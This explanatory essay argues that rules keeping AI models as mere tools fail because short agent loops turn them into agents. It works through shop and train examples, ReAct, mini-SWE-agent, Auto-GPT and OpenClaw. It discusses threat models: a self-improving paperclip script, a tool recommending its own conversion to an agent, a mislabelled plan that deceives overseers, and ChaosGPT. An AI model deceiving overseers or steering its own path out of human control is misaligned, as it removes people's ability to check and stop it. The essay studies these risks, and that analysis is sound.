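# Why rules that keep AI models as tools fail once other software makes them agents

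## What is a tool-only rule, and what is the argument against it?

A tool-only rule permits artificial intelligence (AI) that answers questions or computes things on request, and forbids AI that acts on its own. A legislature could write such a rule into law, and a company or research group could adopt one as a design principle. The rule appeals because it keeps a person between the AI's advice and any action that follows. The main argument against it is that if inspectors examine only the AI model, a model that passes can still become the central part of a system that acts on its own, because ordinary software can supply what the model lacks.

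### Models, calls and agents

Most of the models at issue today are large language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the strength of a connection by its usual name, a *weight*. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next fragment of a text. After that, the weights determine what the model outputs for a given input, except that each fragment is drawn at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can produce different answers.

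A *call* is one request to a model, in which text goes in and text comes out. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that the weights do not change during use, so the model carries no memory from one conversation to the next. A chatbot can use what the user typed a minute ago because the chat program stores the transcript and sends it along with each new message. The model then processes the conversation afresh. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls the model a "stateless inference engine" for this reason.

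The chat program is a simple *scaffold*, which is all the software around a model that builds its inputs, stores records, runs tools and decides when to call the model again. Many writers say "harness" or "wrapper" instead. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, uses "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for the part of an agent that is fixed code rather than weights, but some authors give the two words separate meanings.

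Suppose Anna has to be in York by noon on Saturday. She pastes a timetable into a chat window and asks the model which train to take. The model's answer is the 8.02, and she checks it and buys a ticket. She has used the model as a tool. Now suppose a friend writes her a short program, called a scaffold, that sends the same model her goal (York by noon on Saturday, for under £60) and a list of permitted steps: search the timetable, check a price, buy a ticket. The model outputs a line of text requesting a search. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The second output names the 8.02, but that train has no seats left. The program adds that fact, the next output names the 7.31, and the program buys the ticket with Anna's card.

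The weights are the same in both cases, and in both the model only turned text into text. Yet the second arrangement is an *agent*: a running system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting and adjusting to results without a person choosing each step. The cycle of asking for a step, carrying it out and feeding back the result is the *agent loop*. Willison (2025) gives a shorter definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (LLM stands for large language model). The word's meaning had been unsettled, and he had earlier gathered 211 definitions of it from people on Twitter. If Anna's friend had written a program that always searches, then prices, then buys the first result, people would now call it a workflow rather than an agent, because the programmer and not the model's output fixes the order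 of events.

### Who proposed tools in place of agents

The proposal is older than these models. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term to 2011 and to Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Karnofsky set the idea out at length in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an assessment of a charity that hoped to see a superintelligent AI built with goals friendly to humanity. He objected that the charity had overlooked a safer option. His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings.

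Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two short sets of instructions, which both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. A tool then summarises that calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives that scored well, whereas an agent executes the action. He thought that these steps are separable in nearly all modern software, so programmers can choose not to write the part that executes. He expected a very capable AI in "tool mode" to be far safer because it would have no overarching want, and so no motive to deceive anyone about its results, and because people could inspect its reasoning and run tests before they acted on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the charity in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, preferred to call such systems planning oracles, an oracle being a machine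 that only answers questions.

More than a decade later, the physicist Anthony Aguirre turned a similar preference into a policy proposal for governments. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre argues that governments should not allow a system that is high in all three, and he would enforce this limit partly with caps on computing power. He worries least about systems high in only one property, such as an automated auction bidder, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, or AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which is highly capable but narrow. Systems high in two would need a good deal of care.

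Aguirre's test is therefore looser than a ban on agents, and his table of terms counts some "competent but narrow and controllable agents" as tools. But the test becomes stricter as models improve. Once a model is both very general and very intelligent, autonomy is the only property left to limit, so the test is effectively a tool-only rule. Autonomy is also what Anna's friend added with a short program. In a footnote to the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre concedes that developers may struggle to build a very general and very intelligent system that nobody could readily make autonomous.

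*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model design called "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals to pursue in the world.

### Three forms of the rule

These proposals point to different things that a rule might require, and the argument against tool-only rules bears on them unequally.

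A rule on *outputs* allows the model only to answer. It is based on Karnofsky's reporting step. The rule barely restricts a language model in its plain form, because a language model only returns text. The line requesting a timetable search was also an answer, and it became an action only because a program was set up to treat it as one. A stricter version would restrict which questions the model answers. In a footnote, Aguirre suggests oracles that "shy away from answering action-oriented questions".

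A rule on *training* forbids developers to give the model agent training, meaning practice on multi-step tasks with tools. This usually involves reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, credit agent training with much of the skill of the agents now in commercial use, so a ban would remove a real source of that skill. Aguirre's other suggestion, that developers train "myopic" models to be poor at planning, also falls under this type of rule.

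A rule on *design* requires the model to be a *predictor*, built to estimate what is true or likely and to have no goal of its own. Scientist AI is a detailed example.

A model can satisfy one form of the tool-only rule and break another. For example, suppose a chat model has had months of agent training, but its owner only lets the public ask it questions. The model satisfies the rule on outputs but breaks the rule on training.

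### The argument

The earliest clear statement of the argument is in the emails in which Karnofsky first worked out his idea. He exchanged them in May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. They discussed a program that would predict the consequences of possible actions and print the result (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn called such a system inherently unstable because someone only had to connect "a trivial 'master' program" to it. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the predictor to find which packets of data to send across the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them.

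Karnofsky answered by sketching his tool in a few lines of code. The code predicts and scores the outcome of each available action, then reports the best action to the user. Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to turn this into an agent by adding a main loop. "Probably though not definitely", Karnofsky replied. He was unsure because a program that can only send packets might get less done than a well-funded human with a body, but he did not dispute that the result would be an agent. He also remarked that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, which he considered neither easy nor tempting.

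The best argument against his case for tools starts from the same premise. If calculating and executing are separate steps, a cautious programmer can leave out the execution step, but anyone else who can query the finished tool can write that step and add it back.

In general form, and applied to present-day models, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule tests the model alone.
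2. Whether something is an agent depends on the whole running system, of which the model is one part.
3. The parts that a compliant model lacks are cheap, and adding them requires no change to the weights.
4. Therefore a model that complies with the rule can sit inside a system of the kind that the rule exists to prevent.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* writes θ for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, and holds that the two jointly determine what an agent does. A *weights-only rule* applies its test to the model regardless of what software later surrounds it. Such a rule is a condition on θ, but being an agent is a property of the pair (θ, Σ). The rule therefore achieves its purpose only if, for every θ that passes, no affordable Σ turns the pair into the forbidden kind of agent. A single scaffold that does so defeats the rule, and someone may write it long after the inspection.

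A weights-only rule, by definition, tests only the model. Whether a particular law or proposal is such a rule depends on its text.

Whether agency belongs to the running system is also a matter of definition, and current usage gives good support for saying that it does. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an operator who gives one model read-only access to a database in one deployment and permission to write to it in another. The second deployment has more agency, although the model is the same. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on law, likewise argues that agency emerges from the combination of the model, the software around it and the permissions that someone grants it. A defender of the rule could instead define an agent as a thing with goals of its own. Weights might conceivably hold such goals, and then it would make sense to inspect the model for them. But the narrower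 rule would not cover Anna's program, which spends her money even though its only goal is the one that her friend typed in.

The claim about the missing parts needs evidence, though half of it is again true by definition, because a scaffold is the part of an agent outside the weights and building one doesn't change them. The claims that the parts take few resources to build and that they are enough to make an agent worth worrying about are empirical. Aguirre notes in his table of AI capabilities that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". He gives a 90% chance that agency at the level of a human expert will come from combining current methods with other known techniques, and a 5% chance that it will come from scaling up current methods alone. These are one author's forecasts and don't measure what a scaffold adds to a model whose weights stay fixed.

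The argument supports a weaker and a stronger conclusion. The weaker one, that a compliant model can be part of an agent, follows almost from the definitions. People who write tool-only rules fear the stronger one, that such a model can be part of a capable agent, and whether that is true depends on the model. A small, weak model in a loop counts as an agent, but it may never get Anna to York. Reid and colleagues call the surrounding software "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent, since much of the skill has to come from the model itself.

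The argument also does not apply to every tool-only rule, because a rule can cover more than the model. Aguirre applies his three-property test to systems, and he wants guaranteed limits on what any autonomous system can do. Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would build agents anyway in a race for power, and he proposed security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones, which would restrict people rather than weights. A regulator could also require checks inside the tools that a system uses. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes database tools whose code rejects any request outside set limits, whatever text the model produces. A rule that required such checks wherever a model can reach a customer database would apply to the scaffold as well as the weights, so switching scaffolds would not avoid it.

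## How does ordinary code turn a question-answering model into an agent?

The easiest way to judge the argument's third premise, that the missing parts take little work to build, is to build them. Suppose Martin runs a village shop and wants 20 boxes of tea on the shelf by Saturday, for at most £60. He has a stock list that his till keeps up to date, accounts with two wholesalers that take orders through their websites, and access to a model that answers questions. The program below connects them. It is written in pseudocode, which has the structure of a program but leaves out the details of a real programming language.

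```
goal         = "A village shop wants 20 boxes of tea ..."
instructions = "Explain briefly what the shop should do next ..."
record       = empty
repeat up to 30 times:
    answer = ask_model(goal + instructions + record)
    step   = find_advice(answer)
    if step is "nothing more": stop
    result = carry_out(step)
    add step and result to record
```

Only the line with `ask_model` uses the model's weights. The function `find_advice` searches the answer for a line that begins with "Advice:". `carry_out` is a short list of cases in which "count" makes it read the stock list and "order" makes it fill in a wholesaler's order form.

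Working agents have the same structure. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, describes an agent as "just a big loop", and its first version of one takes about 60 lines of real code. A post from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes one pattern shared by agents for coding, web search, email and databases.

### A worked example: keeping tea in stock

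The first call sends the model this text:

> A village shop wants 20 boxes of tea on its shelf by Saturday and can spend at most £60. Harlow sells tea at £3.10 a box and Pell at £3.50.
>
> Explain briefly what the shop should do next. Finish with one line that begins "Advice:" and has one of these forms: count the tea; order N boxes from Harlow or Pell; nothing more.
>
> Record so far: empty.

The model outputs, "The shop needs to know what it has before it buys anything. Advice: count the tea." The code reads the stock list, finds four boxes of tea and adds that to the record.

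The second call sends the same text, except that the last line is now "Record so far: 1. Count the tea: 4 boxes." The model outputs "The shop is 16 boxes short, and Harlow is cheaper. Sixteen boxes would cost £49.60. Advice: order 16 boxes from Harlow."

At this point a chat program would show Martin the answer, and he would decide what to do. Here `carry_out` sends the order to Harlow's website under Martin's account without anyone reading the advice. The website rejects the order because Harlow has only ten boxes left. The code adds the rejection to the record and repeats the loop.

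The third output is: "Harlow can supply 10 boxes, which leaves 6 to find. Advice: order 10 boxes from Harlow." This time the order goes through. The fourth is: "The shop has £29 left, and 6 boxes from Pell would cost £21. Advice: order 6 boxes from Pell." That order goes through as well, so the record in the fifth call is:

> Record so far:
> 1. Count the tea: 4 boxes.
> 2. Order 16 boxes from Harlow: rejected, only 10 in stock.
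> 3. Order 10 boxes from Harlow: accepted, £31.00, arriving Friday.
> 4. Order 6 boxes from Pell: accepted, £21.00, arriving Friday.

The fifth output is: "Four boxes on the shelf and 16 on order make 20, at a cost of £52. Advice: nothing more." The program stops.

All five outputs are advice that a neighbour could have given Martin, and a rule on outputs would allow every one of them. If he replaced `carry_out(step)` with a line that prints the advice and waits for him to type in what happened, he would have the kind of tool that Karnofsky described, and the model's outputs could stay exactly the same. To keep the shelf full all year, he would only have to set his computer to run the original program every morning.

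Many current models can output a requested action in a fixed format, so the code doesn't have to search for a line of advice. The model still only requests the action, and the code carries it out. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, explains that "without tools, Claude can only respond with text". The kit's code runs any tool that the output requests.

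### Which part supplies what

| What makes the whole an agent | Where it comes from | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting goal | Code | The same goal text goes into every call |
| Memory | Code | The record |
| Perception | Tools | The stock list and the wholesalers' replies |
| Action | Tools, which the code operates | The order forms |
| Persistence after failure | Code and weights | The code calls again after Harlow's rejection, and the weights yield a smaller order |
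| Choice of the next step | Weights | Working out that the shop is 16 boxes short and where to buy them |

An inspector who examined Martin's model would find no lasting goal, memory or means of placing orders. They would find that the model is good at choosing a sensible next step, but any good adviser needs that skill.

An agent's persistence depends on both code and the model's weights. *Agents* (2026), a short essay on agent design, points out that programmers set the loop in advance but not what the model requests inside it. Asked to repair a failing software test, a weak agent edits the file and reports that it has finished. With the same loop, a strong one runs the test again, finds another fault and repairs that before reporting. According to the essay, this habit of checking comes mostly from instructions in the prompt (the text sent to the model), and increasingly from training.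 Anthropic describes similar behavior in Claude. When a user blocks an action Claude has requested, the code returns a rejection message, and Claude's next output usually tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

By contrast, the code alone keeps the agent going from one call to the next, so Martin's program could have sent the third call to a different company's model.

### Kinds of memory

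Martin's record is the simplest kind of memory, a growing conversation that the code sends in full each time. Willison regards this as an agent's short-term memory and thinks the basic loop already includes it. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also resends the whole history at every step, so that customers can use it without leaving any conversation data on OpenAI's servers.

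Resending the whole record each round is wasteful. If each round adds 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), then after *n* rounds the model has processed 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. After 100 rounds that is about 5 million tokens, although the record contains only 100,000. Reusing the computation from earlier calls makes the amount of processing grow in proportion to the length of the record instead of its square (InfoQ, 2026).

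Reuse doesn't remove the other limit, the context window. This is the most text a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool requests in a single turn and exhaust the context window.

Many scaffolds therefore replace the older part of the record with a summary when the context window is nearly full. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a set of notes comparing five coding agents, lists two, Pi and Gemini CLI, whose own code gets this summary from a language model. In such agents, part of the memory also comes from the model answering a question that a tool-only rule would allow, "What matters in this record?"

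Files last longer than either. Anthropic's kit can load a file of standing instructions and send it with every request, and it can save a session so a later run can continue from the same point. *Agents* also describes handoff documents, which are structured summaries that one run leaves for the next. It warns that an agent without some record of this kind will repeat its earlier mistakes.

When the files grow too large to send, the code can use retrieval, which means searching a large store and sending the model only the relevant passages. Suppose Martin has five years of sales figures and his program uses the model to work out how much tea to order for December. The program could find the figures for previous Decembers and send only those. The search can match words or, in more elaborate versions, compare numerical representations of meaning. The code can also provide search as a tool,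 to be run when the model's output requests it. Willison considers extra tools the most promising way to provide long-term memory.

### ReAct: a text model prompted into acting

The shop example assumes that a model can choose steps well enough without being trained for such work. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of this in *ReAct*. They used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, without changing its weights. For each type of task, they wrote one to six worked examples, put them at the start of the prompt and ran the model in a loop.

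Their notation describes any agent of this type. At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an action. A policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. In the shop example, the context is the text of the call, and the model's weights determine the policy.

ReAct enlarged the set of possible actions from *A*, the moves that the environment accepts, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all pieces of text. An item from *L*, called a "thought", doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it joins the context and so affects later steps. The sentences before "Advice:" in Martin's calls work the same way.

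Yao and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In HotpotQA, the model has to answer questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, and in FEVER it has to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. For both, the model could request a search, look up a phrase on a page or give its answer. ALFWorld is a text game set in a household, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a lamp. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a description.

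| Task | ReAct | Actions without thoughts | Another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 27.4% | 25.7% | 29.4%, reasoning without actions |
| FEVER | 60.9% | 58.9% | 56.3%, reasoning without actions |
| ALFWorld | 71% | 45% | 37%, a system trained on expert play |
| WebShop | 40.0% | 30.1% | 28.7%, a system trained by imitation and reinforcement learning |

The two interactive tasks matter most here. On ALFWorld, ReAct was compared with BUTLER, which had learned from about 100,000 expert runs for each type of task. The 71% is ReAct's best result from six versions of the prompt. The average was 57% and the worst was 48%. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that a fine-tuned GPT-2 did much better than BUTLER, but they left it out because its developers had trained it on all the task types together. On WebShop, human experts reached 59.6%.

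The question-answering results are weaker. Systems trained specifically for HotpotQA and FEVER scored 67.5% and 89.5%, far above any prompted method. Model size also mattered. When Yao and colleagues prompted versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion weights on HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four methods. It became the best of the four after they trained those smaller models on 3,000 successful runs. A loop needs a capable model, and training the model on the loop's format helps.

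*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes why ReAct worked. It concludes that the benefit came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the task at hand, not from mixing thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contained. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, harmed performance. This seriously limits how far the 2022 results extend to unfamiliar tasks, but it does not overturn the more basic result that a model with unchanged weights could complete multi-step tasks once someone had shown it a few similar ones.

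Yao and colleagues saw the risk in connecting a language model to tools that act on the outside world. They restricted their experiments to Wikipedia, which the model could read but not edit, and to a simulated shop. Connecting the loop to a different tool would have been enough to make the purchases real.

### mini-SWE-agent: a current scaffold in about 100 lines

Scaffolds became more elaborate after ReAct, and then some became simpler again. In 2024 researchers at Princeton and Stanford released SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, and put much of their effort into special tools and interfaces for it. A year later they asked whether an agent could be a hundred times simpler and work nearly as well, and built mini-SWE-agent. The project's page, *Nano SWE Agent*, explains that more capable models had made much of the earlier scaffolding unnecessary.

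The agent has one tool, a command line called bash. A command line carries out typed instructions such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. The agent can use bash to read and write files, run other programs and use the network, so the scaffold needs no separate code for each kind of action.

The code also doesn't manage context. It adds each step's model output and command result to one list and sends the entire list with the next call. Every command runs in a fresh session, so moving to another folder in one step has no effect on the next. The agent picks the command out of ordinary text, which the mini-swe-agent page claims lets it work with "literally any model". A rule banning the special format in which newer models request tools would not stop the agent, because it doesn't need that format.

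Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, prints the full text of one run. The task concerned the Collatz sequence: start with a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Mathematicians conjecture that every starting number eventually reaches 1. The prompt asked for a test of the conjecture and for the number up to one million that gives the longest sequence. The run took four calls:

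1. The first output contained a command to list the files in the folder.
2. The next contained a search for any existing Collatz code, which found nothing.
3. The third contained a complete program and the command to run it. About a second later it had found that every starting number up to a million reached 1, and that 837,799 gave the longest sequence, with 525 terms.
4. The last contained an agreed phrase that means the task is finished, and the loop ended.

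The roughly 100 lines of code are the central part of the agent. A little more code contacts the model and runs the commands, and all of it relies on an operating system, a command line and a network that other people built long ago. Martin's program can be short too, because his wholesalers already take orders online. If they took orders only by telephone, the program would need software that can make calls.

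SWE-bench, the benchmark of software faults on which the same team compares models, describes mini-SWE-agent's method as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". The code has changed little since 2022, but the models have changed, and today's commercial agents owe much of their skill to agent training, as Reid and colleagues noted. Good results with mini-SWE-agent therefore show how little code a capable model needs, but not that a model without agent training would do equally well. ReAct is better evidence about models without agent training, although its tasks were easier and its prompts contained examples similar to them.

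### Where the loop breaks down

The model may give an answer that the code cannot interpret. For example, Martin's model might output "Order sixteen or so from whoever is cheaper", which matches none of the permitted forms. Lieret and colleagues report that weaker models do this more often. They treat the failure as one more result. If the code does not find exactly one command, it adds a reminder of the correct format, with an example, to the record and calls the model again.

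The code handles stuck commands in much the same way. If the model's output opens a text editor that waits for someone to type, the code ends the command after 30 seconds and adds an error message to the record. In both cases the repair takes a few lines of code, but the model still has to correct the mistake in its next output, and the code can't guarantee that it will.

Loss of context is harder to notice. A scaffold that only adds to its list, like mini-SWE-agent's, eventually reaches the limit of the context window. A scaffold that summarises can continue, but Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation. If Martin had stated his £60 limit only once, at the start of a long record, a summary might omit it and the program might then overspend. His code avoids this by sending the goal with every call. Anthropic similarly recommends keeping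 lasting rules in a file that accompanies each request.

A loop may also never finish. When Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including frequent cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. They suspected this happened because they had set the model to always choose the most likely next piece of text. Martin's program stops after 30 rounds because the model could keep recommending the order that Harlow had just rejected. Gulati shows that mini-SWE-agent also limits steps and cost. Such limits are optional, and Anthropic's kit has none by default, though the company recommends setting a budget.

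A few lines of code can catch a malformed answer or stop an endless run, but the model still has to choose a good next step.

### Veedrac's argument

In the shop, a programmer wrote the loop. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, imagines a case where the loop comes from a model's answer to a question. Someone has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human's and has good reasons to think it safe. The predictor has no wants and no memory, and one pass through its network can do no more than about ten seconds of human thinking. Its training gave it no conception of itself as a particular thing in the world.

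The builder asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The builder then asks for a better way, and the model writes a script of a few lines. The script calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again for a program to carry out each idea, and runs the programs.

Veedrac explains this answer without assuming a hidden motive. The model had been trained to give good answers, scripts that call language models were a known technique, and a script that tries many ideas at once is a plausible way to get paperclips. In the story, the builder reads the script and decides not to run it.

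Veedrac then considers other possible outcomes. The script might have crashed or placed a lot of annoying orders. In the worst case, one of the calls returns an observation that the programs are badly coordinated, along with code to fix that. Further calls add error handling, a database of earlier results and ways to shut down wasteful copies. The resulting system improves itself and pursues paperclips relentlessly, although the model's weights are unchanged.

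Veedrac therefore concludes that the danger comes from "optimality", roughly how good the model's answers are across a wide range of problems. The agent only puts good answers into effect, and it can be crude: "All the agent piece has to do is pump the optimality machine."

The conclusion about crude agents fits the evidence from ReAct and mini-SWE-agent, where a short loop was enough to turn a model's answers into completed tasks. The paperclip script is even simpler than Martin's program. It runs each idea without sending the result back to the model, so it doesn't adjust to what happens. It would need a record of the results to become an agent in the full sense. The self-improving system is more speculative, because the post offers no experiment to support it and a long series of steps has to go right. One commenter objected that the post reads more like a story than an argument.

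The same commenter made the more specific objection that Veedrac treats making a plan and executing it as separate skills, although people have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does not plan everything in advance and produces each action when a program calls it. The shop example supports this reply. Martin's program never had a complete plan, and the order for ten boxes came from a call made after Harlow had rejected sixteen. The objection does apply to a tool that answers once and is then switched off.

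Another commenter asked why a model with no concept of itself would produce advice suited to its role in a larger system. Veedrac answered that the prompt can describe that role. The model then only needs to continue the text sensibly, whether or not the description is true. Martin's calls also rely on description in the prompt, since all the model's information about the shop is in the text that the code sends.

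Veedrac also doubts that narrower prohibitions would help. If the builder forbids the model to recommend calling itself, a good answer might recommend calling some other model. If the builder asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, sufficiently good advice might include dangerous new technology. In the factory case, people cause the harm by following the advice, so this worry would remain even if nobody wrote a loop that turned the model into an agent.

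The builder's refusal to run the script could count in favour of tools, because a person prevented the model's answer from being carried out. A commenter replied that programmers were already sharing a tool for operating a computer's command line through GPT-3, and that somebody could easily build one that runs the model's code at the press of a button.

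## Who adds the missing parts, and has it already happened?

Martin let his program place orders instead of printing advice because he wanted tea on the shelf and had other things to do. The argument against weights-only rules depends on the existence of people like him. If scaffolds were easy to build but nobody had a use for one, a compliant model would remain a tool.

### Why people might prefer agents

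Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect that people will turn tools into agents, one economic and one related to learning. The "want" in the title is a metaphor for pressure on the people who build and buy AI.

The economic reason for removing the person begins with delay. If the model needs *m* seconds for each step and a person needs *h* seconds to read the advice and carry it out, removing the person makes the work 1 + *h*/*m* times as fast. If Martin takes 50 seconds and the model takes 10, his program runs six times as fast without him. With a newer model that answers in one second, the program runs 51 times as fast without him, so he gains more by removing himself as models get faster. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a firm's decisions, improving the software can at most double the firm's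 speed. Such a firm might accept an agent that is worse than the human in other respects.

People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", a human plays with the help of a chess program. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human errors increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Overseers who rarely need to intervene also lose the skill to do it well. Besides, most users want a result, such as arriving somewhere, more than they want advice, such as directions.

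The argument about learning is that an agent can learn from fewer examples because it can choose its own data. Suppose Martin wants to find the highest price, up to £10, at which his regular customers will still buy a box of tea. There are about 1,000 possible answers to the nearest penny. A program that sets the price itself can try £5, then £7.50 or £2.50 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. It needs about ten trials, while a program that learns only from prices picked at random would need something like 1,000. For such simple problems, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

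Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how large any advantage is.

The argument about learning is weaker than it seems, because Gwern counts many things as actions, including attention (the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input) and the choice of examples during training. A chat model that uses attention can still be a tool. AlphaGo played its practice games on simulated boards, and Martin could put the program's suggested prices on the shelf himself. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit for learning without letting the finished system act on the world. The economic argument doesn't have this weakness, because the gain comes from removing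 the person. But Gwern links to a dissenting view. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### Armstrong's argument that a tool might recommend its own conversion

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, describes a different way a tool could become an agent. A person asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available, which include the tool itself. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The conversion might be a side effect of a complicated plan. People might also consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that it effectively became an agent.

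One commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion is already an agent. The reply was that the system could just be ranking plans by quality, as a tool does, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top of the list. If an agent is a running system that acts, the reply is correct, because a ranked list does nothing until someone uses it. The objection is stronger against Armstrong's wording. He describes the tool as "motivated" to have people convert it, and a system with its own motives is not the tool Karnofsky had in mind.

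A later commenter tries to get the same result without assuming the tool has motives. Suppose the tool scores each plan by its chance of success if people adopt it. Two plans would each make the tool an agent and give it resources, but one is described honestly and the other is labelled "How to give everyone a hug and a pony". People would stop the honestly described plan, so the mislabelled one scores higher and the tool recommends it. This argument works only if the tool scores the description along with the plan, whereas Karnofsky's tool writes its summary after scoring.

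Other commenters pointed out that most requests are limited. Someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get a plan for world traffic. The reply was that Google's programmers had narrowed the search in advance, and that doing so safely for a very general system is the hard part. The dispute remains theoretical. The people who built the best-known early agents had the idea of building them without a machine suggesting it.

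### GPT-3, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, letting their code call it as a service. Within weeks, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run unattended. We know of the attempt only from later recollections, which don't include results, so it is evidence of how soon people tried this but not of how well it worked. GPT-3 could handle only about 2,000 tokens per call, which the output of a few commands would have filled.

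The idea became widely known in the spring of 2023. On 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a program that called OpenAI's models. The user typed in a role and a few goals, and Richards's code supplied the loop, web search, access to files and a searchable store of earlier results. By default, the program asked the user to approve each command, but in "continuous mode" it ran commands without asking. Within about a month, the project had more than 100,000 stars, or public bookmarks, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

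Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI a few days after Auto-GPT. It also ran on OpenAI's models. His script kept a list of tasks and used three prompts in turn to have the model do the top task, propose new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list. The original version had a lasting goal and a memory but no tools, so the model could only "do" a task by producing text about it, which the code stored for later calls.

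Neither program worked well. Auto-GPT's users complained that it repeated searches, broke tasks into ever smaller ones and rarely finished anything substantial. It was also expensive. Fifty calls that each filled GPT-4's standard context window of about 8,000 tokens cost around $12 at OpenAI's prices that spring, whether or not Auto-GPT finished the task. An anonymous user started a copy called ChaosGPT in continuous mode and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but got no further.

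These failures count against the stronger conclusion that a compliant model can become part of a *capable* agent, but not against the claim that people are willing to try building one. One person set up ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity.

### OpenClaw

The best-known recent case is OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger started in November 2025 as a weekend project, "WhatsApp Relay", according to his announcement on the OpenClaw website. He named it Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, and it became known as Clawdbot. After Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name, he changed it to Moltbot and then, at the end of January 2026, to OpenClaw.

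According to *Clawdbot* (2026), a history of the project by the software vendor Morph, the first prototype took an hour to build, and Steinberger connected Claude to WhatsApp so that it could read messages, browse the web and run commands on a computer. Remote OpenClaw, an unofficial site that sells add-ons, dates tool use and lasting memory to December, so the first version may have done less. According to the site, OpenClaw now works with Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, and models that users run on their own machines.

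Fortune (2026) contrasts OpenClaw with "standard models that wait for a prompt" because OpenClaw is always on and can manage email and control a web browser. The model inside OpenClaw still runs only when prompted, as in any agent loop.

The project spread quickly. Willison (2026) dates its first published code to 25 November 2025 and found 196,000 GitHub stars and 600 contributors less than three months later. Fortune had counted more than 145,000 stars by early February. The project also inspired Moltbook, a social network meant only for agents, and a Super Bowl advertisement by a company that promised an easier version.

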